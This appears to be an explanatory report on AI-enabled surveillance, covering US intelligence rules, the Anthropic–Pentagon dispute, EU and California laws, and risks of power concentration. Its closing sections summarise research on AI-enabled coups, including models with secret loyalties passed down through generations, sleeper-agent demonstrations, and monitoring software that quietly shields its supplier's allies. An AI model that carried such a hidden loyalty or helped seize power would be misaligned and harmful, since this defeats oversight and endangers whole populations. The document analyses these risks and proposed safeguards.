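Government agencies can buy employers' records through the same market. The credit bureau Equifax runs The Work Number, which collects pay and job records from employers and payroll companies and sells them to lenders and government agencies, mostly to check incomes. Location data would be more revealing. If the maker of a delivery company's routing app sold its data to a broker, an agency could buy a record of a driver's movements over the past year. Because the job required the app, the driver would have had less choice about it than Chatrie had about Location History, which he could have left switched off.

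### Rules written for human analysts

The rules give agencies a lot of discretion over data they already hold. A 2024 framework for US intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of sensitive commercial data, but it doesn't list location tracking as sensitive. Each agency decides for itself whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew its predecessor's rules on AI in national security. The replacement memorandum requires AI use to respect civil liberties but leaves the details to a policy framework due in September 2026.

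Foreign intelligence programs collect even more sensitive material, because they capture what people say. A law called Section 702 lets the National Security Agency target foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the agency also collects messages from Americans in contact with them. The law lapsed in June 2026, but the program continued under earlier court approvals while Congress argued over renewing it.

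Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains how LLMs could weaken the safeguards on Americans' information. Agencies must delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless a senior official approves a written reason to keep it, and a model can write thousands of these reasons. Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst must file a request to learn who it is, but a model may be able to work out the name from context. An analyst who searches for an American by name leaves a record, but may be able to find the same person without typing the name by asking a model who is organising a protest.

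The FBI broke the search rules long before it had LLMs. A court found its violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested at protests and for political donors. Software could make such abuse easier to catch, because an agency can store every question its analysts ask and have another model flag those aimed at Americans. But somebody outside the agency would have to insist on this and read the results.

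### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over whether existing law limits this kind of surveillance enough. The military had been using a government version of Anthropic's Claude models since March 2025. Anthropic's terms of use for that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not directly see how the military used the model, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

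In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

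Anthropic refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because the dispute involved two statutes. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight other companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

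Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", and called such surveillance illegal. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, made the government's other argument, writing that authority over the military belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the military uncertain about what it can rely on.

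Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes what is possible with surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

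Anthropic, the Pentagon and OpenAI have all said they oppose mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI says its own deal bans it, but they may mean different things by the term. Just Security points out that the government doesn't count buying commercial data as surveillance. A contract that bans mass surveillance without defining it might still allow the Pentagon to have a model profile millions of Americans from records it has bought. A clear definition would help more than a general promise, but Anthropic's own restrictions would also have been hard to enforce because it couldn't see how the military used Claude.

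The two courts disagreed about the blacklisting. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and again on August 27. In August she found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and it had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic right after declaring the company a danger.

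On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive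 since 2018.

Neither lawsuit is likely to settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze data it has bought, because both are about how it punished a supplier. Anthropic told the appeals court that the September ruling puts other companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Even without punishment, one company's refusal does little to limit surveillance, because the Pentagon can turn to eight other companies that are willing to sign.

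### Face recognition in the European Union

The EU has put more of its limits into legislation. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places. The exceptions are searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, and looking for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

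Even then, a country first has to pass a law allowing such searches, and a court or independent authority has to approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they have to stop and delete the results. The act also bans anyone from building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage.

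The rules are looser for footage that police search later. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not when they are first trying to identify a suspect from evidence tied directly to a crime. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The distinction between live and later searches may matter less to protesters than it does in law, because police in China and Iran did much of their surveillance after the crowds had gone home.

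The AI Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Other laws, such as national constitutions and human rights treaties, would therefore govern a European defence ministry's use of an LLM to profile citizens. So the act would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or action because they think someone may be watching. It is hard to measure, since people who keep quiet leave little trace. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the law scholar Jon Penney measured it indirectly by tracking views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency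 was collecting. Views dropped by about 20 to 30 percent after the leaks, depending on the method, and the trend turned downward.

The fall in reading of encyclopedia articles about terrorism is good evidence that people avoid harmless things when they feel watched, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and nobody had been arrested for it. It can't show how many people avoided the articles out of fear, because interest in terrorism may also have faded for other reasons. Penney partly addressed this by checking less sensitive articles, which showed no similar fall.

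Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment with 255 people for *Under Surveillance* (2016). She reminded a random group that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. Among people who considered the monitoring justified, those who thought most Americans disagreed with them became less willing to give their opinion. The sample was small and people only said what they would do, but the result suggests that monitoring mostly discourages people with minority views from speaking.

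In their essay for Schneier on Security, Penney and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that AI surveillance could slow social progress by preventing people from breaking bad laws. They give the examples of same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana, which were once illegal and which many people considered immoral. Over decades, the public came to accept both while they were still illegal, and then the laws changed. For that to happen, some people had to break the law long enough for others to see that it did little harm.

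Countercultures that broke the law could exist because enforcement was imperfect. If police detect one act in a thousand, someone who breaks a law 100 times has about a 10 percent chance of getting caught. If cameras and software detect one act in ten, the same person is almost certain to be caught. Few people would then join such a counterculture, and its members would have trouble finding each other.

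The essay does not measure this effect, and a reasonable counterargument is that strict enforcement can make a bad law unpopular. If the police had fined everyone who smoked marijuana, including a large share of voters and some politicians' children, legislatures might have repealed the ban sooner. That depends on the government enforcing the law against everyone. If officials can choose whose violations to pursue, they can spare the powerful and punish an unpopular minority, as they often did with gay men.

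### The case for watching public places

The robbery in Virginia is a fair example of how monitoring can help the public. The robber took $195,000, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), and almost four weeks later police still had no suspect. Phone data then led them to one. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted some uncertainty about how often the technique works, and it exposes bystanders. At the second step, officers looked at the movements of nine people, including trips to private homes, a school and a hospital, although at most a few of the nine could have been involved in the crime.

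The evidence on ordinary cameras is better. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Piza, Welsh and colleagues combined 76 evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The cameras worked best in car parks and had no clear effect on violent crime. Most of these systems relied on people to watch the footage, so AI might reduce crime further by detecting more. It would also intrude more on privacy, because most of the footage previously went unwatched.

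Machines could also make enforcement more even. A patrol officer chooses which speeding driver to stop and can let a friend go, while a speed camera photographs every car above the limit. But officials still decide where the cameras go. A city that puts most of them in poor neighbourhoods will fine mostly poor drivers, even if every camera works consistently.

Better information might also lead police to stop fewer people on a hunch. In 2011 New York police made about 685,000 street stops, and nearly nine in ten led to neither an arrest nor a summons, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's analysis of police data. If cameras had shown officers who was carrying a stolen bag, they could have left many of the others alone. Being recorded by a camera may be less intrusive than being searched against a wall. But the benefit depends on police making fewer stops once they have the cameras,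 and a department that judges officers by how many stops they make has little reason to cut back.

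## What workers and citizens can do to limit monitoring and to watch back

A police body camera records both the officer and the driver during a traffic stop, but the police department usually decides who sees the footage. AI lets anyone analyse records cheaply, but access to the records and the power to penalise wrongdoers mostly stay with those who already had them.

Suppose a residents' group can get hold of one in ten of a town's contracts, and one in twenty of the problems it reports leads to a penalty. The town can see all its residents' tax returns and penalises nine in ten of the cheats it finds. If each side notices 5 percent of the wrongdoing in the records it holds, a corrupt contract has a 0.025 percent chance of leading to a penalty and a false tax return has a 4.5 percent chance. If AI raises the share noticed to 80 percent, both chances rise sixteenfold, to 0.4 percent and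 72 percent, but corrupt officials still face almost no risk of a penalty.

### Mutual transparency

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin argued that cheap cameras would spread regardless of the law, so the important question was who could look through them. He imagined two cities with cameras on every corner, one where only the police can see the pictures and another where anyone can, and where the police station has cameras too. Brin preferred the second city, because officials behave better when they know citizens can watch them.

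The engineer Steve Mann called watching from below "sousveillance", from the French word for "under". In *Sousveillance* (2003), Mann, Nolan and Wellman describe taking cameras into shops that were filming their customers. Staff often objected to being filmed.

Schneier replied to Brin in 2008 that equal information doesn't give people equal power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can look up the driver's record and make an arrest, while a driver who learns the officer's name can file a complaint. Opening both sides' records could therefore help the stronger side more.

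Watching back works best when someone powerful acts on the evidence. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on his neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Getting that conviction took mass protests, state prosecutors and a court as well as the video.

### Checking on officials

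Field experiments on corruption also suggest that watchers' power matters more than their number. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 percent to 100 percent cut the share of spending that went missing by eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to take part in the monitoring had little effect on average.

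Brazil's federal government chose towns by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Avis, Ferraz and Finan estimate that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent, mostly because officials came to expect legal penalties.

Citizens have been able to use software to analyze data about officials, but they have had less power to act on what they find. In 2016 a group of Brazilians raised money online for Serenata de Amor, a project whose program, Rosie, looked for suspicious expense claims by federal deputies. The group could do this because Congress already published the claims. It soon reported hundreds of suspicious claims, involving more than 200 deputies. Some deputies paid money back, but the group couldn't force anyone to do so.

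Once a law has opened records, AI can make them much easier to use. California began releasing files on serious police misconduct and use of force in 2019. In 2025, universities and news organisations published a searchable database of about 1.5 million pages, organised with the help of AI. At 300 words a page, reading them all would take a person 30,000 hours and cost $900,000 at $30 an hour. Muse Ember, the cheap model priced earlier, could read them for about $60 once they are in text form. A lawyer can now search for an officer's past cases in minutes, but finding them doesn't ensure that the officer is disciplined.

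Police departments can use their own footage in the same way. Voigt and colleagues (2017) used software to analyse transcripts of nearly 1,000 traffic stops in Oakland and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones. Camp and colleagues (2024) later compared the city's footage from before and after officers were trained, and found that they more often did things the training encouraged, such as explaining the reason for a stop. Other changes may have contributed. Both studies needed the city's cooperation. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Seattle's police had stopped using a commercial program that analysed body-camera audio after the officers' union objected. The officers were workers resisting monitoring by their employer, and their success also made it harder to hold them to account.

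Drivers for ride-hailing apps can see their own pay but not anyone else's. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, who had used their legal right to request their data and then pooled it. After Uber began to vary fares and pay by algorithm in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent and drivers earned less per hour, which no single driver could have shown. The study gave the drivers good evidence for a lawsuit or a strike, but it did not oblige Uber to pay them more.

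### California's four laws

Rules can make a step in monitoring expensive again, or give workers some of the access and power they lack. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four such laws for California's workplaces. Unions had pressed him to sign nine AI bills and said his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of the nine, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Workers could put pressure on Newsom because of his political ambitions rather than anything they could do at work.

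The table shows which of the four steps of monitoring (collecting, understanding, deciding and enforcing) each law affects. The last row covers the ban on emotion recognition at work in the European Union's AI Act.

| Rule | Step it makes costly again | Who can enforce it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Deciding: a person has to corroborate dismissals and discipline based mainly on software | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | July 1, 2027 |
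| AB 1883 | Understanding: no AI inferences about emotions. Collecting: no neural data | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | January 1, 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Collecting: no surveillance in bathrooms | Labor Commissioner, public prosecutors | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 | None: employers must disclose layoffs caused by AI | State officials, and workers in court | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Understanding: no AI inferences about emotions from faces, voices or bodies | National authorities | February 2, 2025 |

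Workers can't bring their own lawsuits under the enforcement sections of the first three laws. Another California statute, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets employees sue for penalties under much of the state's Labor Code, so some will probably try to sue under that act instead.

### Telling workers

Disclosure doesn't make monitoring more expensive, but it can help workers object, bargain or leave. In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have made employers notify workers before using software to make decisions about them. In his veto message, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for "even the most innocuous tools", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). SB 947, the successor to SB 7, requires notice only after an employer has relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone.

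California's SB 951 deals with AI replacing workers, not monitoring them. Employers with at least 75 people at a site already have to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more. If AI is a substantial cause, they will also have to state how many of the layoffs it accounts for, which tasks it will take over and what kind of system it is, according to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), which reproduces the law. The penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). An employer that attributes layoffs to ordinary cost-cutting can leave AI out of the notice, and workers would struggle to prove that AI was a substantial cause.

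New York City's law shows how easily a disclosure rule can fail. Since 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not use such tools, but outsiders can't tell, because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

Disclosure rules have more effect when an agency inspects workplaces. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to give workers their quotas in writing. In 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for about 59,000 violations at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed. The fine was large only because the penalty of $100 per violation applied to so many workers. The new laws set penalties of either $500 or up to $500 per violation, which could also add up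 if the commissioner has the staff to investigate.

### Banning certain data

AB 1331 began as a much broader bill. The 2025 version would have restricted surveillance in break rooms, cafeterias, smoking areas, and workers' homes and cars, and required employers to switch off monitoring tools during breaks and after work. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce set out their objections in *AB 1331 (Elhawary) Workplace Surveillance* (2025).

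Some of those objections were strong. A camera in a hospital cafeteria films people who are on duty and people on a break at the same time, so the hospital can't switch it off only for those on a break. Security software has to run continuously to detect an attack, and GPS trackers that are switched off every evening won't help find a van stolen at night. The letter also pointed out that California requires employers to watch for heat illness during cooling breaks. These are good reasons to exempt security and safety tools, but much weaker reasons to let an employer use the same footage to discipline someone for a long lunch. A law could allow the camera but ban using its footage for that kind of discipline.

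The legislature narrowed the collection rule instead. CalChamber's *2025 major victories* (2026) lists stopping AB 1331 in 2025 as a success, and the version Newsom signed a year later covers only bathrooms. Another California law already banned filming and audio recording there, so AB 1331 mainly adds protection from other devices, such as location trackers and wearables.

Employers may still check these devices when a worker enters and leaves, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), which seems to let them time the visit. Amazon workers have said they were afraid to go to the bathroom because the company counted it as "time off task", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026). Workers with that problem need a rule about how employers use the time they measure, and AB 1331 doesn't contain one.

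AB 1883 also became narrower before it became law. The April 2026 version would have banned tools that infer whether workers are engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union, or that analyse how they walk. It would also have limited face recognition to unlocking devices and secure areas, and let workers and their representatives enforce the law. Cities and counties objected that a court might apply the ban on inferring protected activity to ordinary ID badges or to Slack. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), the final law bans only AI tools that infer emotions or collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity).

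The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a style of typing, and it has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban doesn't cover software that judges a person's mood from the words of an email. California's law isn't limited to biometric data, so it probably covers an LLM that reads staff messages and labels people "frustrated" or "disengaged". But the EU's maximum fine is higher, at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A California employer with 1,000 monitored workers would face at most $500,000 in penalties if each worker counted as one violation, though a court could add damages.

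It is less clear whether either ban covers software that scores how workers sound. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that because she has a hoarse voice, she struggled with a system that rates her empathy. The vendor could argue that the system measures how well she serves patients, not what she feels. Courts will also have to interpret a clause in AB 1883 that allows monitoring "to ensure safety". The clause could permit cameras that detect when a truck driver is angry or distressed, or only cameras that make no inferences about emotions.

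### Human review of dismissals

SB 947 bans California employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies mainly on software, a person has to corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the software's output if that person finds it wrong or can't confirm it. Once the worker's side shows that software played a part, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely mainly on the software.

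Unions and their allies cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for major decisions about workers, and a fifth of those managers let it make final decisions without human input. These are rough figures from a company that sells career services. If they are right, the ban on relying solely on software would affect about one manager in eight.

The rule restores some of the effort of deciding, but perhaps not much. In June the bill required "an independent investigation", but the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the data the software used. A manager who looks at the same keystroke log may well repeat the software's mistake. Interviewing the worker or looking at the finished work would be a better check, which the law allows but doesn't require.

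EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and a court can refuse to accept a token human review as real involvement. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled for several drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app. Uber argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. Uber later had to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the ruling.

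Business groups say SB 947 will be expensive to comply with and that any mistake will lead to expensive lawsuits. The reviews themselves should be cheap. If each takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, a firm with 1,000 employees that disciplines or dismisses 50 people a year on software's advice would spend $5,000 a year. The risk of lawsuits is a more serious objection, especially for small firms, because courts can award punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

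That risk is also the main reason to expect employers to comply. The $500 penalty alone would deter an employer from skipping a $100 review only if the chance of getting caught were above 20 percent.

The law shouldn't prevent an employer from reacting quickly to fraud, because it doesn't count access-control tools as decision systems. A bank can still let software lock a suspected thief out of an account while somebody investigates.

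SB 947 also leaves out many decisions and people. The committee's analysis describes delivery drivers who lost a bonus because cameras in their vans counted it against them when other cars cut them off. The law covers discipline and termination, so a driver would have to persuade a court that losing a bonus is discipline. Earlier versions also covered independent contractors and "deactivation", in which an app stops giving a driver work. Uber and Lyft opposed the bill, and the final version covers only employees. Bajgiran, a law student, argues on the labour-law blog OnLabor that cheap monitoring already lets companies control people closely without employing them. Protecting only employees gives companies another reason to do this.

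A small change of wording may matter for unions. According to the committee's summary, the bill in June banned software that would "predict or take adverse action" against workers for using their legal rights. The law now says "predict and take adverse action". An employer that uses software to predict which site will unionise, then sends managers there to argue against unionising, may not be breaking this law, because it hasn't punished anyone.

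### Seeing and correcting the data

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the bill would at first have let workers get a copy of the last 12 months of data that software had mainly relied on in decisions against them. The current version gives them only a "meaningful, objective description" of the data, and only after a disciplinary decision. This change matters because the Uber study depended on copies of the data. With a year of records from each of 500 warehouse workers, their union could use a cheap model to check whether the software penalised older workers or people on certain shifts, which it couldn't do with descriptions. Employees of larger private companies can still request copies under California's consumer privacy law, which has covered them since 2023, but government employees can't.

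Lansing writes that *Bossware Comes to California* calls for rights to correct data and to appeal, and mentions workers who lost their jobs and couldn't find out who to talk to. SB 947 at least requires employers to name a contact. A right to correct data helps when a record is false, such as a shift logged under the wrong name. It would do little for Pillion, who needs a right to contest the software's conclusion, because the recording of her voice is accurate but the software draws the wrong conclusion from it.

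### Bargaining over monitoring

Collective bargaining can limit how employers use monitoring data and give workers a way to enforce those limits. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS bars the company from firing a driver based solely on GPS data unless the driver was dishonest. A driver who thinks UPS has broken this rule can file a grievance through the union without waiting for a state agency to act.

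Under SB 947, a union contract may waive the law if it does so explicitly and "provides protection from algorithmic management", a phrase the law doesn't define. A strong union could trade the waiver for something better, such as an appeal to an outside arbitrator, while a weak one might agree to it for little in return.

German employees have a stronger right, because their elected works councils can block an employer from introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance until the two sides agree or a conciliation board decides. It is hard to tell how much difference this makes. In the OECD survey described earlier, far fewer managers in Europe than in the United States reported software that evaluates workers, but Europe also has stricter privacy laws. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer review research on European workers' formal say in company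 decisions and find mostly small effects on wages and other outcomes, though that research did not isolate monitoring. More direct evidence is that privacy and labour laws kept Meta's recording program out of Europe.

### Leaving, refusing and private channels

Workers can also act individually, and the simplest way to escape monitoring is to quit. *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, by McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025), contrasts workers, who can quit, with people in prison or on parole, who can't leave. It mentions that one company's productivity software has been sold for use on both groups. But quitting helps only if the worker can find an employer that doesn't monitor. If half of the employers in a town use the software, a worker needs two job offers on average to find one that doesn't. If nine in ten use it, the worker needs ten.

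Refusing also gets harder as more people accept. Suppose 10 of 100 job applicants are unreliable and always refuse monitoring. If half of the 90 reliable applicants refuse too, only 18 percent of those who refuse are unreliable, and an employer learns little from a refusal. If only five reliable applicants refuse, 67 percent are. Employers will then avoid anyone who refuses, so even reliable people who value their privacy will feel pressure to accept. A legal ban or a union agreement avoids this problem because nobody has to refuse individually.

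Workers can also talk on encrypted apps, which stop their employer from reading messages on their way between devices. But once someone opens a message on a work laptop, software like Meta's, which captured images of the screen, can record it. If each member of a 20-person group chat has a 1 percent chance of reading it on a recorded device, the chat has an 82 percent chance of staying private. If each has a 10 percent chance, that falls to 12 percent. Workers can agree to use only their own phones, but one careless member can still expose the whole group.

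In some industries, using private channels for business is also against the rules. American regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion since 2021 for failing to keep records of staff's business messages on apps such as WhatsApp. The rules exist partly to catch fraud, and they don't stop bankers from discussing their pay on their own phones. But a cautious bank may discourage private chats between colleagues altogether, because it can't see which are about work.

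## Forecasts that AI will concentrate power

Unions, courts and regulators can limit monitoring only while employers and governments still have to heed them. Some researchers expect AI to weaken these checks until a small group controls a whole country, an outcome they call power concentration. Cheap monitoring could let a ruler watch the population and stop opposition before it grows, and watch the officials and soldiers he depends on. AI could also do those people's work, including the monitoring, so that he needs fewer of them.

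The evidence from China is mostly about watching the population. There is much less evidence about watching insiders, although insiders have removed far more rulers than crowds have.

### The ruler's guards

A ruler needs armed people to control the population, and people with enough weapons to do that can also remove the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

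Rulers have tried to protect themselves by paying their guards well, splitting them into rival forces and moving officers around before they build a following. These measures cost money or make the army worse at fighting. A ruler can also have a secret police force spy on the army, but its chief may then become a threat to him.

Insiders are much easier to monitor than a whole population because there are few of them. Suppose a ruler depends on 10,000 officers and senior officials. At the prices used earlier, having GPT-6.2 Astra reason about 100 messages a day from each of them would cost about $7.5 million a year. If ten of them are plotting, a 99 percent accurate test flags those ten and about 100 innocent people, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier search of a million people. The ruler doesn't need proof, because he can send all 110 to posts far from the capital, though this might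 lead some of the innocent ones to start plotting.

Monitoring also makes it harder to recruit for a coup. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and the ruler has a 2 percent chance of finding out about each approach. The plotters then have a 67 percent chance of recruiting all 20 undetected. If monitoring raises the risk to 15 percent per approach, their chance falls to 4 percent. They could leave their phones at home and talk outdoors, but 20 officers whose phones are all unused on the same evenings may attract attention.

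Somebody still has to run the monitoring system, and that person could hide a plot by deleting flags. The ruler could read 110 flags himself, or have two agencies check each other with separate models. Either measure would reduce the number of people he has to trust, but not to zero.

A government that knows about opposition still needs people willing to crush it. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had informants throughout the city, and the government had assembled police and soldiers, but the troops and police did not open fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Better surveillance would have helped the government little that evening, but armed machines that followed orders might have saved it.

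### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI replaced the people whose help a coup requires. The report was published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It describes three dangers: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

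Singular loyalty means that the AI doing the work of soldiers or officials obeys one person or a small group. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robot soldiers in a hurry. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other units from intervening.

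Surveillance is one job that loyal AI could do. Governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack staff. With AI, a president could have every opposition donor's taxes investigated. Human inspectors might refuse, work slowly or call a journalist, and the president would have fewer of them to monitor if software did the inspecting.

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their researchers with AI. A chief executive could order that AI to hide a loyalty in the next generation of models. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought a model that had it. Researchers have built, only as demonstrations, "sleeper agent" models that conceal their goals until they can act on them.

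A ruler who used AI to watch his officers would have to worry that the software had been secretly set up to serve its supplier, for example by leaving the supplier's allies off the list of suspects. Dictators have as much reason as democracies to worry about this, and it may make some of them reluctant to dismiss their human guards.

Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. This could happen if one company gets far ahead, a government merges the leading projects, or executives keep the best model for themselves. In the report's example, a president with sole access uses AI to win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, declares an emergency and eventually dissolves the legislature. Surveillance helps him find opponents, but the takeover also depends on propaganda, legal strategy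 and hacking.

Forethought called the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" in April 2025 but gave no probability. The scenarios show how a coup could happen. To calculate the probability of one scenario, a forecaster would need to estimate how likely it is that an army buys robots, that their command structure is flawed, that somebody tries to exploit the flaw and that nobody stops them. If each step had a 50 percent chance, the scenario would have a 6 percent chance, and if each had an 80 percent chance, it would have a 41 percent chance.

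### Watching the people who control AI

Many of the safeguards Forethought proposes are forms of monitoring aimed at powerful people. AI companies would log how their staff use the most capable models, and people and other AI systems would review the logs. Outside auditors would search models and training data for hidden loyalties. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check it regularly, so that nobody could alter the model unnoticed. These controls would have to apply to chief executives too.

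Other proposals would spread control more widely. Armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers, fit autonomous weapons with off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgment, and divide command so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup. Legislators from all major parties would learn what the leading models can do. AI systems would refuse to help break the law, and might alert outsiders when someone asked for help with a coup.

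Some of these measures would slow down work, and a leader who wanted power could try to remove them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by Hadshar for people choosing careers, acknowledges this problem and says it isn't clear how easy power concentration is to prevent. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even modest obstacles might deter them. It also argues that the government alone can't change some safeguards, such as the terms in a supplier's contract. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic weakens this second argument, because the government punished the company for its terms and signed deals with eight other companies.

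### Amodei's argument

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current autocracies are constrained because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. He argued that AI would remove this constraint. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

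Amodei also expects powerful AI to be able to break into almost any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. The list would contain many errors, but the resentment of people wrongly punished would be much less of a problem for the ruler if they had no chance against an automated army.

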